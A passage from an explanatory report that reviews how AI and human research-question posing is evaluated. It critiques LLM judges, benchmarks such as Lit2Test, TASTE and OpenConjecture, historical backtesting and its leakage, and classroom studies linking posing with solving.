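| Clarity | 1 | "Very large" could mean 500 worms per square metre or 5,000 | Very little |
| Answerability | 3 | Researchers could add different numbers of worms to similar plots before sowing | Which study would tell the two explanations apart |
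| Importance | 2 | Farmers who encourage worms might need to know when to stop | What would follow from each answer |

A judge can score a question's clarity by reading it carefully, but scoring its answerability takes some solving skill. The 40 fields can't settle the question, because a single count per field doesn't show whether the worms or the bad harvest came first. A judge who stops there might give the question 0, while one who thinks of adding worms to plots would give it 3. Since the question is the same, the three-point difference reflects the judges' ability to design an experiment.

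Adding up the scores can also rank a question that has already been answered above one that hasn't. The question above gets 8 out of 12. If earlier studies have already settled whether earthworms affect wheat yields at all, asking that broader question would get 0 for novelty, but it could get 3 on everything else, for a total of 9. An evaluator can prevent this by giving every question with a known answer a total of zero, but someone then has to find out whether the answer is known, which can be hard even for specialists.

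### Experts and the 665 geometry problems

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, built an agent that writes research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One part writes a problem and explains why it is good. A second part criticizes both, and the first revises them until the second part accepts them. Both parts use OpenAI's GPT-5 models. People supplied the standard of taste, as they did for Lenat's program AM, by instructing both parts that a good problem shows deep insight, connects different fields and is extremely simple to state.

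Chen and Jiang chose 200 research directions and asked for five problems in each, which would make 1,000. They report 665 and don't explain the difference. If the agent or the researchers discarded the other 335, the 665 are already a selected group.

After what they call human verification, Chen and Jiang concluded that many of the problems were unknown to experts and had research value. They also found the problems "not so exciting" and noted that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture, a simply stated question about three-dimensional shapes that took about a century to answer. They don't say how many of the 665 problems anyone checked, who the experts were, or how many problems they counted as "many". Their conclusion therefore can't serve as a score for problem-posing, because "many" could mean 100 new problems or 600.

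The comparison with the Poincaré conjecture is also too demanding to be informative, because almost no problem that a human mathematician poses would pass it. A better test would mix the agent's problems with open problems from recent geometry papers and ask experts to rate them without knowing which were which.

One of the two problems that Chen and Jiang print shows how hard novelty is to check. It concerns exotic spheres, which match an ordinary sphere if creases are allowed but not if the matching has to be smooth. It also uses the "soul" of a space, a finite core of certain endless spaces without negative curvature. For example, the soul of an endless cylinder is a circle around it. The problem ends by asking whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of such a space and, if so, what the smallest number of extra dimensions is that the space needs. The agent describes this final version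 as equivalent to the rest of the problem.

Chen and Jiang write that, as far as they know, nobody had studied this problem. But mathematicians could already answer the final version. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere with no negative curvature. Extending that sphere along a line, as one extends a circle to make a cylinder, produces a space with the exotic sphere as its soul, so the answer is yes, with one extra dimension. The problem also asks which exotic spheres work and whether twisted versions of the construction exist, and this argument doesn't settle those questions.

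Searching for the problem's wording would not have found this answer, because the 1974 result is about a sphere, not souls. A judge has to connect the two, which means solving part of the problem. The agent's critic evidently missed the connection.

The agent's explanations could also distort the scores. For this problem, the agent wrote that solving even one case would "shed profound light" on how curvature limits smooth shapes. An expert who reads that first may rate the problem more highly than one who sees only the question. Evaluators can avoid this by removing the explanations or having one person write all of them in the same plain style.

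### Language models as judges of novelty

Experts' time is scarce, so developers often ask a language model to rate research ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared such ratings with those of experts. The study started from 746 recent computer science papers, all among the most cited in their subfields. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that had influenced it and the gaps it addressed, then wrote out its research questions, which gave 1,434 reference questions in total.

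Six models received the earlier work, but not the paper that followed, and each wrote five questions. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap and for non-obviousness. These are the score bands for non-obviousness:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | A follow-up that any reader would propose |
| 1 | A somewhat obvious extension |
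| 2 | A question that takes thought to formulate |
| 3 | A striking angle that the earlier work doesn't hint at |

The judges gave the best of GPT-5.5's five questions in each case an average of 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the reference questions. Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the reference question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each judge found each question less obvious.

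| Judge | GPT-5.5's question | Reference question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

In one case, the earlier work was the paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play well under a particular rule of shogi. The reference question was how to use a search method like AlphaZero's when training language models to reason. Both experts preferred the reference question, but both language models chose GPT-5.5's.

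The experts and the language models clearly leaned in opposite directions, but the study provides little evidence that any of them could rank individual questions. The two experts agreed in 60% of cases. Given how often each expert chose each side, they would have agreed in about 49% of cases if their choices had been unrelated. The experts agreed with the language models in 22% to 40% of cases, always within five percentage points of the rate that unrelated choices would give.

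#### The best of five against one

Some of the language models' preference for GPT-5.5 comes from giving it five attempts. If its five questions and the reference question were equally good, GPT-5.5 would have written the best of the six 83% (5/6) of the time. Across the whole benchmark, when Gemini saw all six questions together, it rated at least one of GPT-5.5's above the reference question for non-obviousness 79% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that Gemini overrates questions written by models.

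The same selection probably affected the 50 cases. The "best" of GPT-5.5's five questions was presumably the one that the language models had scored highest, and the same models then compared it with the reference question. The experts had not chosen it, and if their preferences differed, they may have thought it no better than the other four. Picking one of the five at random would make the comparison fairer.

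Limiting how many drafts each model can write is even more important when the judge is flawed, because each extra draft is another chance to produce a question that the judge overrates.

#### Narrow questions and hindsight

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and tied too closely to the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the language models score how far each question depended on a particular paper's method, data or results. Even GPT-5.5's least dependent question averaged 1.17 out of 3, compared with 0.47 for the reference questions. The language models could thus detect narrowness when prompted to score it, although they had not lowered their novelty scores for it.

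The original prompt encouraged narrow questions by telling the models to base every question on a gap in the supplied papers and not to bring in outside themes. When the researchers removed such restrictions, the dependence score of Gemini's questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the reference questions. But the average non-obviousness score of Gemini's questions, now assigned by Gemini itself, also fell from 1.81 to 1.46. The two experts still preferred the reference questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases, so narrowness was not their only objection.

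Hindsight may be part of the explanation. A language model wrote each reference question after seeing what the finished paper had contributed, and some of the questions reveal part of the solution. One question is how a "stepwise process reward model" could improve a method for speeding up text generation. Choosing that tool was part of the solution, and naming it makes the question look less obvious. An expert who prefers this question may be giving the authors credit for solving the problem as well as for posing it.

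Sinhahajari and colleagues told the language-model judges to compare each question only with the supplied papers and to ignore any other knowledge of the field. A question that another paper had already answered could therefore get 3 for originality. This restriction makes the scores easier to reproduce, but they show only how much a question differs from a few papers, not whether it is new to science.

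#### Matching what researchers did next

Another approach checks whether a model proposes what researchers went on to do, instead of using novelty ratings. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad directions but were far behind in concrete approaches.

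This gives the evaluator something like an answer key, but it penalizes good questions that nobody pursued. Sinhahajari and colleagues also measured how closely each model's best question matched the reference question, on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 came closest, averaging 1.33, where 1 means the same topic but a different question. They don't treat this as failure, since the same papers can lead to many good questions. A low score could mean that a model is bad at choosing questions, or that it found a good one the researchers had missed.

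### Stating in advance what would prove the idea wrong

The Lit2Test benchmark tries to make proposals easier to judge by requiring each one to include a test. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models fill in six fields, which together they call a contract. The table shows how a model might complete them for the worm question.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap in the literature | Studies of worms and yields leave out fields with very high worm counts |
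| Hypothesis | Wheat yields fall when there are more than 1,000 worms per square metre |
| Minimal test | Grow wheat in 30 similar plots, ten each with 200, 600 and 1,200 worms per square metre |
| Decisive measurement | Weight of grain per square metre |
| Supporting result | The plots with 1,200 worms yield clearly less than those with 600 |
| Falsifying result | The plots with 1,200 worms yield as much as those with 600, or more |

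The researchers put together 200 groups of four machine-learning papers. The papers in each group shared a topic but left some tension that a small experiment could resolve. Four models each wrote one proposal per group, which gave six pairs per group and 1,200 pairs in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every pair twice, once in each order, and was not told which model had written which proposal.

Gemini chose the same winner both times in 950 pairs. In the other 250, it chose different winners or called at least one comparison a tie. Wang and colleagues left those pairs out when they ranked the models. GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The ranking stayed the same when another language model judged all the pairs, and in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data.

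#### Is the score for the question or the test?

Lit2Test therefore ranks these four models reliably, but mostly on how well they design tests, because each model received an "open problem" along with the papers. For example, in a group of papers about answering questions on long documents, one paper reported that a system makes fewer errors if it first retrieves relevant passages and then reasons about them, while another suggested that retrieving more passages is enough. Wang and colleagues had already found this conflict, and the problem they gave the models was whether the first method helps beyond what more retrieval gives.

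The models still had to turn the open problem into a specific hypothesis, which is a form of posing. But the judge's instructions favour small, decisive tests and penalize large, unfocused ones. When Gemini scored five aspects of the proposals separately for 90 pairs, the size and feasibility of the test separated the proposals most clearly. Falsifiability alone decided only 1 of 180 judgments, because nearly all the proposals stated a usable falsifying result.

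Specifying a result that would falsify a hypothesis also doesn't make the question worth asking. A model could propose that wheat grows taller in fields whose owners have short surnames, name a sample of fields and state exactly which result would refute the idea. The proposal would be clear and cheap to test, but nobody would learn much from it.

Evidence from political science suggests that AI models can be good at designing studies without being equally good at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Scoring a model's study design is therefore a poor substitute for scoring its question. The same caution applies to *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that gives models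 a fixed research problem and measures how efficiently they choose experiments.

An evaluator could adapt Lit2Test to focus on posing by removing the open problem and asking the models only for a question. One strong model would then write a test for each question. The models being evaluated could no longer gain from designing better tests, although questions that suit the test writer would still have an advantage.

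#### Substance and style

Lit2Test includes unusually careful checks on whether its judge, Gemini, responds to writing style. Wang and colleagues rewrote parts of proposals without making their content worse, and Gemini rated all 120 comparisons with the originals as ties. When they introduced an obvious flaw into one field, such as a measurement that couldn't show whether the hypothesis was true, Gemini chose the undamaged version every time. Subtler flaws also made a proposal less likely to be chosen, though less consistently.

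These checks rule out a simple preference for polished wording, at least in proposals that follow the six-field format. They don't test whether Gemini can recognize an important question, because the researchers damaged only the link to the literature, the measurement and the falsifying result.

People agreed with Gemini fairly often, but only on the easier pairs. Three computer science undergraduates judged 90 pairs from 20 of the groups. Gemini had been consistent on 60 of these, and the students reached a clear majority on 39 of the 60. That majority agreed with Gemini on 34 of the 39 pairs (87%). The students' agreement with one another across the sample was only 0.24, where chance would give 0. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence about the many pairs on which the students or Gemini had no clear preference.

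Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, so Lit2Test can't show whether the winning proposals would have produced more useful results. Its scores still depend on a judge's opinion of whether a test looks good.

### Judging as a third ability

An AI system that chooses its own research has to write proposals, recognize the good ones and carry them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured recognition on its own. In its benchmark, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to say which one experienced researchers preferred.

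Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each prompt, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

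These filters mattered because the researchers disagreed so often. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between proposals for the same prompt matched another's.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The first figure is barely better than chance, and the last is based on fewer than 20 pairs. Filtering raises agreement partly by removing hard cases, so a posing score based on one expert's first impression of each proposal would be much less reliable than the 83% suggests.

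Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. Scoring each criterion separately would at least show which disagreements were about weights.

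#### How the models did

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The best model they had tested by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. Nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing would produce.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. Its overall average was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same prompt. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the prompt better, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so some of the gap between models and researchers comes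 from a preference that can be corrected.

Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which stops a model from gaining or losing by the luck of the order but doesn't make its judgment more consistent.

A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with researchers, which isn't always a mistake. If a model correctly predicted that a popular technique would fail, it would lose points for rejecting proposals that relied on it. Someone would have to carry out the research to find out whether the model or the researchers were right.

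#### Is it really separate?

Judging is a separate task from posing and solving, since a model can choose between two proposals without writing or carrying out either. Some evidence suggests it is also a separate ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at practical, multi-step tasks when Baig and colleagues tested them, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

But this evidence has the same weakness as an unreliable posing test. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so most of the differences between models could be noise. Noise this large would hide even a strong correlation between judging and solving. The benchmark also used the researchers' overall scores, which cover the proposed method as well as the question. The researchers also gave one separate score covering the problem, the research question and the intended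 result, and a version of TASTE based on that score would come closer to testing whether models recognize good questions.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of judgments, but they cover a different quality, soundness. It pairs 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, with the soundness scores that reviewers gave those submissions. A model that does well on it can recognize proposals with workable methods, but a sound proposal can still ask a trivial question.

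Even if judging is closely related to the other two abilities, it can greatly affect a best-choice score. Suppose a model writes 100 pairs of proposals, each with one good proposal and one bad one, and submits one from each pair. Choosing at random, it would submit about 50 good proposals. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, it would submit about 60, and with one that is right 77% of the time, about 77, even though the drafts are the same. An evaluator can separate the effects of writing and judging by having one outside judge choose among every model's drafts and comparing the results with those from each model's own choices.

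## Checking posing scores against later outcomes

Judges can agree that a research question is good and still be wrong. Testing a posing score's criterion validity requires comparing the score with what happens when people pursue the questions. Psychologists have mostly compared problem-finding scores with other tests, but AI researchers have begun to carry out proposed ideas or look for them in later papers.

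### Problem finding and creativity in people

Abdulla combined 196 correlations between problem finding and creativity, from 40 studies with 6,649 participants. The average was 0.22, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.32. A correlation of 0.22 means one score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. If both scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half for problem finding has about a 57% chance of being in the top half for creativity.

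The individual correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.99, and chance explains very little of that spread. The table shows the averages for different kinds of studies.

| Studies grouped by | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Measure of creativity | Products such as drawings 0.25; personality and behaviour 0.23; problem-solving tests 0.20; divergent thinking tests 0.20 |
| Subject of the problems | Writing 0.36; general or everyday problems 0.28; art 0.20; science and mathematics 0.16; social life 0.09 |
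| Age | Children 0.30; adolescents 0.11; adults 0.21 |

The differences between measures of creativity were small enough to be chance, but the differences between subjects and between ages were larger.

The 0.99 comes from a 1978 study with 2,636 participants. Two tests can correlate that highly only if both are almost perfectly reliable, so the figure may compare two scores for the same answers. Without it, the overall average falls to about 0.20. Abdulla also counted every correlation separately, although one study supplied more than 30 of them, so the plausible range should be wider. In a statistical check, the results showed the lopsided pattern expected if researchers had left weak results unpublished, though that pattern can have other causes.

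Even with an exact figure, we would know little about whether the problems turned out well. Only 35 of the 196 correlations involved something the participants had made. The rest used questionnaires or tests, and a creativity test can have the same format as a problem-finding test. The sixth graders, for example, listed uses for a spoon in one and problems at school in the other. In most of these studies, nobody later worked on the problems that participants had posed. The careers of the Chicago art students were a more meaningful outcome, but they also depended on opportunity.

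### Research ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) first collected ratings of research ideas before anyone had carried them out. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

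The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall ratings were 4.85 and 4.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The agent had an advantage because it drafted 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Each of the 49 people submitted one idea, and 37 of them thought of it during the study. On average, the 49 placed their submissions around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compares two procedures for producing and selecting ideas, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out.

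The ratings were also unreliable. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other group's scores matched that division only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced each idea.

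| Rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but those differences could be due to chance when each project is counted once. The study is good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

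Part of the reason is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, whereas reviewers of a paper could see whether it had. Some proposals also described work that nobody did. Reviewers praised one AI idea for its planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way. Excluding those six ideas did not change the main result.

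The correlation between an idea's overall ratings before and after the work measures how well the early ratings picked out the better ideas within each group, which a drop in the average doesn't show. It was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas. Si and colleagues thus found no sign that the early ratings predicted the outcome, but they could have missed a modest relationship, especially given how much the first reviewers disagreed.

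These results come from a 2024 model and from ideas about prompting, which researchers can test with few resources. They may not apply to newer models or other fields. The final ratings were also opinions, though better informed ones.

A bigger limitation for measuring posing is that each idea included a proposed method as well as a problem. The question of how to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy could be excellent even if the first proposed method fails. The result also depends on how skilfully the idea is carried out, an objection that *IdeaScientist* (2026) raises to this way of judging ideas. Random assignment stops differences in skill from systematically favouring either group, but an unusually strong or weak researcher can still change the score of a single idea.

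#### Two successors from 2026

Giving every idea to the same automated system removes differences between researchers. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a fixed research pipeline turned ten ideas from each of four methods into short research notes, and a language model compared the notes with their sources hidden. Human raters had already scored the same ideas, and the top two methods tied at 4.025 out of 5 for overall quality. A shared pipeline makes such comparisons practical, but a good idea will look bad if the pipeline can't do the work it requires.

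*IdeaReward* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using existing papers. Two people read short anonymous descriptions of the ideas behind two or four papers and ranked the ideas. Their first choice matched the paper with the better reviews or more citations in 84.5% of 200 cases.

This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations that Si and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Every idea in *IdeaReward* came from a completed paper, so the comparison leaves out abandoned ideas. The descriptions may also reflect what researchers learned while doing the work. A score that separates strong papers from weak ones could therefore still be poor at choosing among untried ideas.

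### Testing models on the past

Carrying out ideas takes months, so some evaluators use completed research instead. They give a model only the literature available up to a chosen date, have it generate questions, and check those questions against later papers.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a related test for general intelligence. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis would ask whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

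This would mix posing with solving. By 1911 Einstein had already published on how to extend relativity to gravity, so the system could find the question in its training data and would then have to answer it. If it failed, nobody could tell whether it had missed the question's importance or couldn't do the mathematics. A posing test would require only questions, and would check whether the system singled this one out from the many others physicists were discussing. Moving the cutoff back to 1906, before Einstein began this work, would also require the system to come up with the question.

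*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a procedure that scores only the questions. The evaluator freezes each question before looking at later papers, then retrieves the eight later papers closest to it in meaning. A judge, usually a language model, then assigns the question one of four outcomes. The table applies these outcomes to the question of whether very large numbers of earthworms harm wheat or instead multiply where a crop has already failed.

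| Outcome | What later papers might contain |
|---|---|
| Answered | An experiment in which adding worms to healthy plots lowers the yield |
| Partially addressed | A survey that finds more worms in some failed fields but can't tell which came first |
| Posed but open | A review that asks the same question without answering it |
| Not addressed | Studies of worms and wheat that never consider very high counts |

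The judge also records what happened to the question's premise. If someone recounted the worms and found ordinary numbers in the two unusual fields, that would refute the premise. Mao treats this as a success, because the question led someone to correct a mistake.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) includes a real case. A 2017 paper had reported surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of HD 209458 b, a planet orbiting another star. Mao's system used papers published before 2021 to generate the question of whether this result was real or an artefact of the analysis. Later analyses with independent methods found a normal amount of water.

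That question was one of ten. Later papers took up all ten, answering two, partially addressing seven and independently posing one. But this standard was easy to meet. In a larger trial with 125 questions per method, later papers took up 73% of the questions from random templates and 96% of those from a language model with a simple prompt. At a rate of 96%, later papers would take up all ten questions in a set of ten about two-thirds of the time.

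The proportion of questions answered separated the methods better, at 39% for systems that first looked for conflicts and weak points in the evidence and 15% for simple prompting. But the labels are unreliable. Two people who independently judged 90 items had an agreement of only 0.17, where chance would give 0. The strongest language models agreed with one another at 0.60, so an evaluator who checked only their agreement would have trusted the labels too much. Mao's comparisons between methods held up with three different judges, which makes them more trustworthy than the percentages.

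### How knowledge of the future leaks in

A test on the past works only if nobody involved in writing the questions uses knowledge from after the cutoff. One of Mao's ten questions is whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope launched in December 2021, a year after the cutoff, so at least the wording reflects what happened later. People had edited several of the questions, which is probably how the later knowledge got in.

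Models can also draw on knowledge from their training. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested ideas against papers published after June 2023, using a model whose training data ran to December 2023. The model could therefore have learned from the first six months of the period it was meant to anticipate, although Jiang calls this overlap a safety margin.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested problem-solving rather than posing, but it shows how much access to answers can change a result. Seven AI agents each attempted 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had resolved in 2026, and had to write proofs that a computer could check.

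| Material available | Problems solved by the best agent |
|---|---|
| None beyond the agent's own training | 7 of 40 |
| Papers and web pages from before the solutions appeared | 5 of 40 |
| The live web | 27 of 40 |

In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with live web access, the agent had fetched a page containing or describing a published solution. On one of Erdős's problems, agents failed all 28 attempts without live web access but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it. In each of those 11 successes, the agent had opened the problem's page or a discussion that linked to the proof.

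Leakage would be harder to spot in a posing test than in a proof test. Yao and colleagues could check which pages an agent had opened before it wrote a proof, but a research question may be only a sentence long, and a model could reproduce one from its training data without opening any pages. A question that closely matches a later paper could therefore be either new or repeated from the training data.

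Of the 110 resolved problems in the full OpenFrontiers collection, 55 have solutions in which an AI system is credited with the key mathematics. Yao and colleagues also report results that exclude, for each agent, problems solved by models from the same company. A posing test may need a similar rule. If one version of Claude suggested a question that researchers later published, another version might suggest the same question only because the two models have similar tendencies.

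The safest approach is to collect questions now and score them later. Mao froze 200 questions from four methods on August 17, 2026, and plans to score them against papers published from 2027 to 2030. No model available in August 2026 could have had access to those papers.

### Good questions that nobody pursued

Even without leakage, matching questions to later papers penalizes good questions that nobody pursued, as with *IdeaTaste*. AI Idea Bench, described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, has an especially narrow answer key. For each of 3,495 target papers, it gives a model the papers that inspired the target and compares the model's proposal with that target alone.

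Jiang compares ideas with a broader set of 27,589 papers on ten AI topics. Each paper gets a score between 0 and 1, weighted 60% on citations and 40% on whether it appeared at a leading conference. An idea gets the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely resembles it, or zero if none does.

On this measure, an agent that read earlier papers scored 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the same model without them. A language-model judge rated the two sets of ideas almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the first agent's ideas, the ones the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on this measure, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel.

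They may well do so, but the scoring rule would tend to produce a negative correlation even if the judge rated novelty perfectly. An unusual idea is less likely to resemble a published paper, and any idea without a match scores zero. If nobody studied fields with very high worm counts, the earthworm question would score zero, while a routine question about worms in sandy soil could score well because someone happened to publish on it. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity.

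The rule can also give a poser credit for other people's work. One of the agent's ideas, about controlling image generators, matched a paper with 1,397 citations. Those citations partly reflect how well the paper's researchers designed and built their method, work the agent didn't do.

An evaluator could estimate how many good questions the matching misses by having researchers pursue a random sample of the unmatched ones. This would bring back the work that tests on the past are meant to avoid, but only for the sample.

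### A question's fate depends on its solvers

Whether a question gets answered also depends on who is available to work on it. An evaluator would have found the Riemann hypothesis unanswered five years after Riemann stated it, and still unanswered in October 2026. A proof existed by the end of November, but the hypothesis was no better a question than it had been in October.

Ordinary conjectures are now also being resolved quickly. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) introduce OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics papers. They gave a random sample of 200 to a series of OpenAI models. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts.

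| Model | New candidate solutions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 82 (41%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 26 | 108 (54%) |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 17 | 125 (62.5%) |

The 125 candidates are 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. About 84% passed a check by another run of the model that had produced them, but no experts verified them. Most of the final model's proofs built on earlier attempts, so the later gains don't come only from stronger models. Still, the conjectures were the same throughout, and the proportion with a candidate solution rose from 41% to 62.5% as the solving effort increased. A typical attempt cost less than two dollars.

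An evaluator who judged questions by whether they were later answered would get different results in different years. Questions from 2020 mostly had to wait for human researchers, while questions from 2026 can be given to models able to attempt hundreds of conjectures cheaply. To compare posers fairly, the evaluator should either have the same solvers attempt their questions over the same period or use a crossed design, in which every solver attempts every poser's questions.

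Some of the candidate solutions also relied on careless wording in the conjectures. One counterexample was the trivial group, which has only one element, and another was a graph with only one point. The conjectures were probably meant to exclude such cases. In a separate review, the models classified many of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as depending on an error or omission in the statement.

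Under Mao's labels, a careless conjecture disproved by the trivial group could count as answered, with its premise refuted, the same result as the question about water on HD 209458 b. But the astronomers corrected a published finding, while the trivial group shows only that the poser forgot to write "nontrivial". To tell these cases apart, a judge would have to check whether the answer addresses what the poser meant and whether fixing the wording leaves the question open.

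## Do posing and solving scores vary together?

A posing score that predicts useful outcomes could still be an indirect measure of problem-solving ability. Researchers can check this by giving the same participants posing and solving tests and comparing how the scores rank them. Mathematics educators have done this with children and teachers, and have mostly found a moderate link. For AI models, MathDuels offers the most direct comparison, but it tested only 19 models, so its results leave a lot of uncertainty.

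### Classroom studies

Two early studies seem to conflict. Silver and Mamona (1989) found no overt link between how well middle school teachers posed problems and how well they solved them, according to Abu-Elwan El Sayed in *Effectiveness of Problem Posing Strategies on Prospective Mathematics Teachers' Problem Solving Performance*. But Silver and Cai (1996) found a link among students in *An Analysis of Arithmetic Problem Posing by Middle School Students*. They gave 509 students a short story and asked them to write questions that could be answered from it. They also gave the students eight fairly complex problems to solve. Good solvers posed more problems, and more complex ones, than poor solvers did.

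Comparing good solvers with poor solvers can reveal a link but doesn't measure its strength. Chen, Van Dooren and Verschaffel (2013), in *The Relationship between Students' Problem Posing and Problem Solving Abilities and Beliefs*, calculated correlations for 69 fifth graders at a rural school near Shenyang, China. The pupils took a posing test with 12 items, writing two problems for each. The next day they took a solving test with ten items. In one, they had to work out how many books a shop must sell in its fourth week to average nine a week, after selling 8, 6 and 10 in the first three (the answer is 12).

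Each pupil received four posing scores. Correctness was the number of acceptable problems. A problem about a hen that lays ten eggs a day did not count, because no hen lays that many. The researchers scored only the acceptable problems for complexity, originality (how rare that type of problem was) and diversity (how much the two problems for an item differed).

| | Complexity | Originality | Diversity | Solving |
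|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Complexity | | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Originality | | | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Diversity | | | | 0.38 |

All four posing scores correlated moderately with solving, at 0.42 on average, although with 69 pupils each true correlation could be about 0.2 higher or lower. The posing scores mostly correlated less with one another. Complexity and originality, which both depended on the structure of the problem, correlated at 0.85, but the other pairs averaged 0.24.

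This is roughly the pattern we would expect if a single ability affected all five scores and the posing scores measured it less accurately than the solving score did. Discriminant validity requires the opposite pattern.

General competence in mathematics explains part of the link. End-of-year mathematics exam marks correlated at 0.71 with solving scores and at 0.21 to 0.49 with posing scores. By this report's own calculation, holding exam marks constant lowers the four correlations between posing and solving to about 0.20 to 0.34. But the exam included word problems, so this adjustment also removes some of the solving ability that the study was meant to measure.

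### Posing and solving with the same material

*An Investigation of U.S. and Chinese Students' Mathematical Problem Posing* (Cai, 1998) used one pattern to test both posing and solving. Cai showed 181 US and 223 Chinese sixth graders four figures made of 6, 9, 12 and 15 dots, and asked them to write as many problems about the pattern as they could. Later the students had to draw the fifth and seventh figures.

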